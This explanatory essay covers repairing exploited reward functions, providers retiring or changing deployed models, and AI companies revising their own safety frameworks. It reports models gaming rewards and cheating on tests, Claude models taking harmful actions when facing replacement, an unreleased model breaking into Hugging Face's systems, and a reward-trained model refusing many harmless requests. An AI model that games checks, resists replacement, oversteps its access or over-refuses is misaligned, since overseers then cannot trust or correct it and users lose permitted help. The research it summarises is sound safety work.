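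To test whether the repaired rewards would work for other policies, the researchers used them to train new policies from scratch. In the three larger simulations, the new policies did nearly as well as possible. Longer training improved them further in the pandemic simulation and did no harm in the traffic simulation, but much longer training in the insulin simulation eventually made them worse by the true reward. The comparisons covered only what policies did after the usual amount of training, so the policies trained for much longer probably behaved in ways that nobody had judged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for about as long as the policies used in the repair, which limits a developer who later wants to use more computing power.

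### Why a reward that suits one policy may fail another

Earlier learned rewards often failed even without extra training. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, taught a simulated two-legged runner with a reward learned from comparisons of its own behaviour. They then froze the reward and used it to train new runners from scratch. When the first runner trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but the new runners performed worse. The longer-trained runner had produced mostly good behaviour to compare, so the reward gave little guidance on how a new runner could get from its initial flailing to running.

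A second experiment used two rooms, with a true reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely left that room, so the comparisons barely constrained the learned reward in the outer one, and the reward network sometimes gave high values to places that should have had none. Some new agents sought out those places and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the one before it.

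Averaging helps because training steers a policy toward the largest error rather than a typical one. Suppose the best genuine reward is 2, and a network makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in 900 places that no comparison covers. The largest error will be about 3.2, so a policy can score higher by exploiting it than by earning the genuine reward. If five networks make independent errors, averaging them reduces the largest error to about 1.4, which is below the genuine reward. Networks trained on the same comparisons may share some errors, so the benefit could be smaller.

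*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) had already pointed out that many rewards can encourage the same behaviour in one setting. In a simple grid game, a learned reward closely matched the true one during training but gave very different values when the setting changed. A repaired reward can fail in the same way. Comparisons with one policy's runs can reveal that policy's faults, but a larger network or a better algorithm may produce others. The method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offers some protection, because the written reward still guides a new policy where there are no comparisons, unless the correction is large there.

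### Closing one loophole after another

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a rule-maker responds to every exploit with another rule. They built 72 simulated regulatory environments, 32 of them from real regulations with later amendments removed. The other 40 had planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds. A language model wrote plans for someone subject to the rules, and a second model simulated the results and scored them. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the system added a rule against it, and training continued.

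The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts. The last three methods never changed the model's parameters.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |
| One large batch of attempts | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Repeated attempts with the new rules shown | 43 | 46 | 51 |
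| Prompts improved by trial and selection | 53 | 52 | 59 |

Training gave the best results on the real regulations but not on the planted loopholes. Even without training, the model found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations in a single batch. These loopholes are publicly documented, so its pretraining data may have included descriptions of some of them.

In five environments where training ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, the highest scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules banned a visible feature of a plan but left the underlying incentive in place, so later plans complied with the wording while working in much the same way. Some of these plans scored lower, which suggests that the rules had at least made exploitation less rewarding. In a separate test, making the scoring penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the discovery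 of the first loophole but hardly reduced the total number found.

These results depend heavily on language models. Gemini 3 Flash simulated the outcomes and judged whether a plan matched a known loophole, though it agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. A model also wrote the new rules, and an experienced regulator might write better ones. Most of the results come from one 30-billion-parameter model. Four other open-weight models trained the same way found 46% to 52% of the real loopholes. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists and don't estimate how much damage it would do in a real economy.

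### Penalising the behaviour or going back

Repeated repair worked better for Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model on a reward learned from comparisons, collected new comparisons of its answers, retrained the reward on old and new comparisons together, and repeated this for four rounds. A larger model judged the answers in place of humans. The learned reward came closer to the judge's each time, though improvements shrank after three rounds and some exploitation remained after four. Exploitation may have persisted in the regulatory simulations because repairs there only added to the list of banned plans, whereas each round of retraining changed how the reward scored answers in general.

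Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for each round of training. Returning to the same early copy of the model was the most reliable, although the model then loses anything useful it learned in earlier rounds. A model that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once it had badly over-exploited the reward, even though the reward had improved. Averaging the parameters of the old and new models helped in most runs but didn't fix the worst ones.

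An early copy is useful only if the developer also cleans the data that follow it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to other responses, and many examples of it ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to suppress the habit. It had also retired the personality, taking it away from users who had chosen it and had not exploited anything.

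Penalising the learned behaviour avoids a restart but requires a way to detect it. Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a failure and $1-p$ for a detected exploit. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the exploit still pays better whenever

$$q<1-p.$$

A model that can solve 40% of problems honestly does better by cheating if the penalty is 0.5, but by trying to solve them if it is 0.75. Every penalty tested cut cheating below 20%, larger penalties worked better, and honest performance kept improving. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating faster but badly damaged honest performance. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best, with almost no cheating and 78% of problems solved.

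The way a developer applies a penalty can create a new exploit. The method in *From Rebound to Remedy* measures how strongly a model's internal activity resembles its activity during cheating, and penalises only above-average scores. If unusually low scores earned a bonus, the model could learn to lower its score instead of solving the problem.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared removing the exploited part of a reward with penalising it. They inferred what a trained language model's reward had favoured, split this into features, and used known examples of exploitation to find the features responsible. The first two columns of results come from a test with a known true reward, and the last from a model that had become too cautious.

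| Training method | True reward | Excess of trained reward over true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Exploited features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Exploited features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

Both targeted methods did much better than the general restraint, with the penalty slightly ahead. But both need roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so they can't help with an exploit that nobody has noticed.

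Fixing the reward on one task may also leave models cheating on others. Khalifa and colleagues trained a Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, and its rate of cheating on a separate programming test rose from 3% to 38%. The largest penalty during training reduced that to 15%. It is less clear whether such training makes models try to please their grader in general. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

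### When to patch and when to replace

Patching is enough when the objective already ranks most behaviour correctly and its errors have a few identifiable causes, such as the penalty missing from the pandemic reward. To check a patch, a developer can train a fresh policy on the repaired reward for longer than the repair took, then judge it by a measure not used in the reward. If the policy still does well, replacing the objective would discard work done honestly under it for little benefit.

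An objective needs replacing when each patch bans another version of the same exploit. If a law makes delay profitable, for example, people will keep delaying until lawmakers change what they gain from it. Replacement also makes sense when errors are so common that fixing them would mean rewriting most of the objective, or when nobody can measure the intended result separately from the reward.

The acceptable amount of remaining exploitation depends on the harm it does. An instruction was an adequate patch for goblins because the worst outcome was an odd metaphor. A reward for insulin dosing that fails under longer training needs at least a strict limit on training, and preferably a replacement. The replacement will have its own flaws that no policy has yet exploited, so it also needs to be tested under long training before anyone relies on it.

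## Changing the terms on which models are deployed

Once people rely on a model, changing it can undo work that its provider never sees. A clinic may have spent weeks adjusting the instructions for a model that summarises patients' letters, while the provider knows little more than how much text the clinic sends. The provider decides which model the clinic gets, what it costs, how much the clinic can use it and what the clinic can use it for. Changing each of these terms affects different things that people have built.

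| What people have built | A different model | A new price or limit | A new rule on permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for one model | May need rewriting | Still work, though long ones may cost too much | Lose their value if the rule forbids their purpose |
| Tests of how well it does a job | Old results describe a model no longer in use | The same budget buys fewer runs | Need new cases for what the model now refuses |
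| Products | May fail in ways that customers notice first | Earn less, or lose money | May have to close |
| Habits | People have to learn a new set of mistakes | People ration their use | People switch provider or give up |
| Attachments | A companion may seem to have gone | Conversations become shorter or rarer | The part that mattered most may disappear |

A better model can still break a product. Suppose a shop's software uses a model to find delivery dates in emails, then passes them to an older program that accepts only numeric dates, such as 04/03. If a new model reads the emails more accurately but writes "4 March", the deliveries will stop. No public benchmark would have revealed the problem, so the shop needs its own tests and enough time to run them. A price rise can do as much damage, even though it requires no rewriting. If a firm charges each customer $20 a month and pays $8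 of that for the model, a 50% rise in the model's price cuts what the firm keeps from $12 to $8.

### Attachments to Replika and GPT-4o

Someone who misses a particular model can't rebuild it by rewriting a prompt. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role play. Many users complained that their companions had turned cold or unrecognisable. In late March Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February, but kept the new rule for everyone else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it and to value the new version less than the old. The most attached users were probably also the most likely to speak up, so we can't tell from the complaints how common such grief was.

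OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the model came back only for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing style. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told users that month that they would get plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it.

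On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had previously restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

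The 0.1% figure understates the loss. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, 0.1% is 100,000. If the figure covers all users and only 5% of them pay, about 2% of the paying users, the only ones who could choose GPT-4o, did so each day. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate it themselves.

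Fifteen days is not much notice. OpenAI had given about three months' warning for GPT-5, which it retired on the same day, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Developers using the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects it to other software, kept it for the time being.

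A subscriber who had lost GPT-4o once could have guessed that they might lose it again, so on Kaplow's view they should have prepared. On Brown's theory, more weight goes to Altman's assurance, which was specific and came from someone with the authority to give it. But OpenAI would not have to run GPT-4o forever under either argument, and it could have kept its word by giving individuals the same 64 days as businesses.

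Subscribers who moved to a newer model may have had to switch again soon after. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.1 as one of the models shaped by their feedback, but retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after it retired GPT-4o.

### Notice and fixed versions

Anthropic gives developers more precise information in *Model deprecations*, which lists when the company announced each retirement and when it takes effect. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. For four other recent retirements, it gave between 60 and 114 days' notice.

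Anthropic also sets a date for each current model before which it won't retire that model, and some of these dates are in autumn 2027. A business that starts building in December 2026 on a model with 60 days' notice can count on only two months of access. If Anthropic has also committed not to retire the model before October 2027, the business can count on at least ten. The date is the earliest the model could be retired, not a prediction of when it will be, and one model was still active after its date of 15 October 2026 had passed.

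OpenAI promises advance notice before it retires a model from its API, but its help page on GPT-4o gives no minimum notice period. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to older models in ChatGPT for some organisations while they update their custom GPTs or finish projects.

Notice of retirement doesn't help if a model changes while its name stays the same. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI updated the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without renaming it. Developers can often avoid such changes by *pinning* a version, which means requesting one exact release instead of whichever release a general name currently refers to. In its late 2025 documentation, Google distinguished stable Gemini versions from "latest" names and promised two weeks' notice by email before switching a "latest" name to another model.

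Pinning a model version only postpones the work until that version is retired. It also may not keep everything that affects a product the same. OpenAI warns that the monitoring around its Astra model may sometimes pause or stop legitimate tasks, so a change to the monitoring could disrupt a product even if the model's parameters stay the same.

The incentive to retire models too early is also an incentive to give too little notice. Suppose retiring a model saves a provider $10,000 a month, and each of its 300 customers must spend $500 to switch with two months' notice or $1,500 with none. Giving two months' notice costs the provider $20,000 and saves its customers $300,000 in total. A provider that considers only its own costs will skip the notice unless it fears customers will leave.

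### Prices, limits and outside tools

A company can also change the terms while keeping the model the same. In June 2025 the maker of Cursor, a code editor that uses other companies' models, changed its $20 monthly plan from 500 fast requests to $20 worth of model use. If a request costs 4 cents, $20 still covers 500 requests, but at 20 cents it covers only 100. Some subscribers received bills they hadn't expected. On 4 July the company apologised for explaining the change badly and offered to refund unexpected charges since 16 June. The refund compensated people for relying on the old terms during the changeover, without committing the company to a plan it could no longer afford.

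Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions on 28 July 2025, a month before they took effect. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and attributed them to people who ran its coding agent around the clock, shared accounts or resold access. People who resold access against the rules had little claim to a warning, and the month's notice mainly helped subscribers who had used the agent heavily but as their plan allowed.

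A dispute in January 2026 was less clear-cut. Anthropic blocked outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on Claude subscriptions, whose fixed monthly price could be far below the cost of the same work through the API. Its terms already restricted automated access without permission, but developers had openly used subscriptions this way. If Anthropic had knowingly tolerated this, Fuller's argument would support a claim to some notice, but not to a permanent discount. Users of these tools may also have a complaint against the toolmakers, who knew or should have known the terms.

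### What happens to retired models

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic commits to preserving the parameters of every model it has released publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least the company's lifetime (quoted in haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Anthropic will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it hasn't promised to act on them.

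Anthropic gives a safety reason for its commitments, as well as concern for users, researchers and possibly the models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A model may have less reason to resist replacement if it expects its parameters to survive and has a chance to state its preferences. The commitments don't establish whether this works, which would have to be tested.

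Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. If models can have claims, the interview resembles the hearing that Brown thinks an agency may owe people before it stops a benefit. The interview takes so few resources that Anthropic doesn't need to settle whether models can have claims before holding one.

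Preservation helps users much less, because they need access to a running model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitments but wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Even limited access would let researchers run old models on new tests.

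### When the company bound by a rule also writes it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company limits its own work. It typically describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases a model with those capabilities. Employees may take a job partly because of these limits, and governments may hold back from legislating because of them. The company benefits if it relaxes the limits, but people outside it bear much of the added risk.

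Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's online version history let readers compare each later change with what was happening at the time.

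| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its "ASL-3" security had to stop | Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards that month |
| February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out crossing a threshold for AI research |
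| July 2026 | Specified that faster AI research crosses the threshold only if overall progress speeds up too | Anthropic's next risk report covered models as of a week later |

The timing looks suspicious, but people often discover that a rule is vague or impractical only when they have to apply it. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it found that three-month deadlines led to rushed evaluations, and it argued that ASL-3 was mainly meant to protect against misuse by large numbers of people, a risk that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. These reasons may be sound, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they are excuses, because the company chose both the changes and when to make them.

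The February rewrite was the largest. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for it. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a RAND report, according to which the highest standard of security for model parameters was not currently possible. Anthropic could have guaranteed its own compliance by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

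Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. According to Semafor, a board member preferred the new flexibility to binding the company in advance.

This is close to Kydland and Prescott's patent problem, because a promise to pause reassures people in advance but is hardest to keep when a pause is due. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the rewrite as a broken commitment, and some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the pause commitment is gone but notes that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards.

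Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, which gave fair warning that details would change, but it is less clear that this warned people the central promise could be dropped. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore had time to publish a draft and hear objections before the change took effect.

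Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards or wait until it can. These promises avoid the problem of pausing alone, but Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether the promises apply.

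Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it can miss without breaking a commitment. By October 2026 it had met one of them, which was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as participants in its bug bounty do. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording and its target date of January 2027, so readers can check whether Anthropic made the goal easier before claiming success.

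### Redefining a threshold

The dispute over AI research turned on what "doubling the rate of progress" means. Under the July version, one way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at a rate $r$ with

$$r\ge 2\max(r_{\text{expected}},\,r_{\text{fastest}}),$$

where $r_{\text{expected}}$ is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and $r_{\text{fastest}}$ is the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase. Doubling is demanding, because capabilities compound. If the computing power and efficiency behind the best models normally grow ninefold in effect each year, a doubled rate means growth of 81-fold.

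Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 units a year, and progress would now have slowed to 4 without AI's help. If AI keeps the rate at 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would have been. But the threshold is 20, so Anthropic hasn't crossed it. Anthropic chose this threshold because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which a steady rate doesn't show.

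Anthropic had settled a related ambiguity in April, when it said that readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but that it meant doubling progress in capabilities. Both times, the company chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet. Those readings may still be right, since a threshold that triggers too early can waste effort on the wrong danger, but a company that interprets its own rule should expect outsiders to notice such a pattern.

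In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing to investors, in which it based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid reaching it. A day earlier, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the announcement concerned the company's rate of progress, not a particular model. But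 the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, so a decision about the whole company doesn't clearly require one.

### OpenAI's framework and Astra

OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new version as better organised but not much of a commitment, because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

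On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the revised framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated it.

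On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, stricter isolation from the internet and new monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

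OpenAI then judged Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI was judging its own model and had a commercial interest in releasing it. But because it hadn't rewritten the threshold first, critics could compare its decision with a rule published before it knew what Astra could do.

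OpenAI was still writing new rules at the end of September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The changes OpenAI announced in 2026 therefore mostly added duties, whereas Anthropic's February rewrite removed that company's most demanding duty.

### When a change can take effect at once

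Safety justifies changing the terms without notice when serious harm could happen during the notice period, or when notice would help people exploit the danger. Both conditions apply to Astra's limits on hacking. The limits also block some honest security researchers, whom OpenAI plans to admit gradually through a separate access programme. This delays their work, but a month's notice would have given attackers another month to use the model without the limits. The provider should still explain the change as soon as it safely can, and restrict it to the dangerous use where possible.

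The retirements of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't meet either condition. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on models that more people use, and Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones. These are good reasons to retire a model, but they don't justify rushing it. If a provider believes that an old model harms some of its users, it can protect them immediately and give everyone else normal notice. It should make the case for harm openly, so that safety doesn't become a pretext for saving money.

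For safety frameworks, advance notice matters more when a company loosens a rule than when it tightens one. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause training. A company that wants to remove a safeguard can usually wait two months, which gives outsiders time to find problems. Anthropic's policy, however, only requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission.

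### Checking a revision from outside

Outsiders first need to know what changed. Anthropic publishes its old versions and a list of changes, but they shouldn't have to depend on a company's own archive. ConductAtlas (2026) saves dated copies of companies' policy pages, each with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later alteration. It recorded that by 19 August OpenAI's safety page featured newer material in place of the April 2025 framework.

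When the evidence about a model is private, readers need more than the text of the policy. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and other unpublished data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This is a reasonable compromise because readers can at least learn whether they are missing something important. In November OpenAI began a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

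The companies still choose their reviewers and can stop inviting critical ones. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring that reviewers have no financial interest in the company and by letting the trust veto its choices. Laws in California and the European Union add duties that a company can't change on its own, and OpenAI has a separate framework for meeting them. These laws don't necessarily stop a company from weakening its voluntary promises, but they can require it to publish and follow some safety framework.

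A reviewer could also apply the old and new rules to the same model, much as testers run one model on two versions of a benchmark. If both sets of rules permit its release, the revision hasn't helped the company this time. If only the new rules permit it, the company should have to explain why the old safeguard was wrong, and the reviewer should publish an opinion before the model goes on sale. METR or another reviewer could have done this with Anthropic's February and July definitions of the research threshold, using the models the company had at the time.
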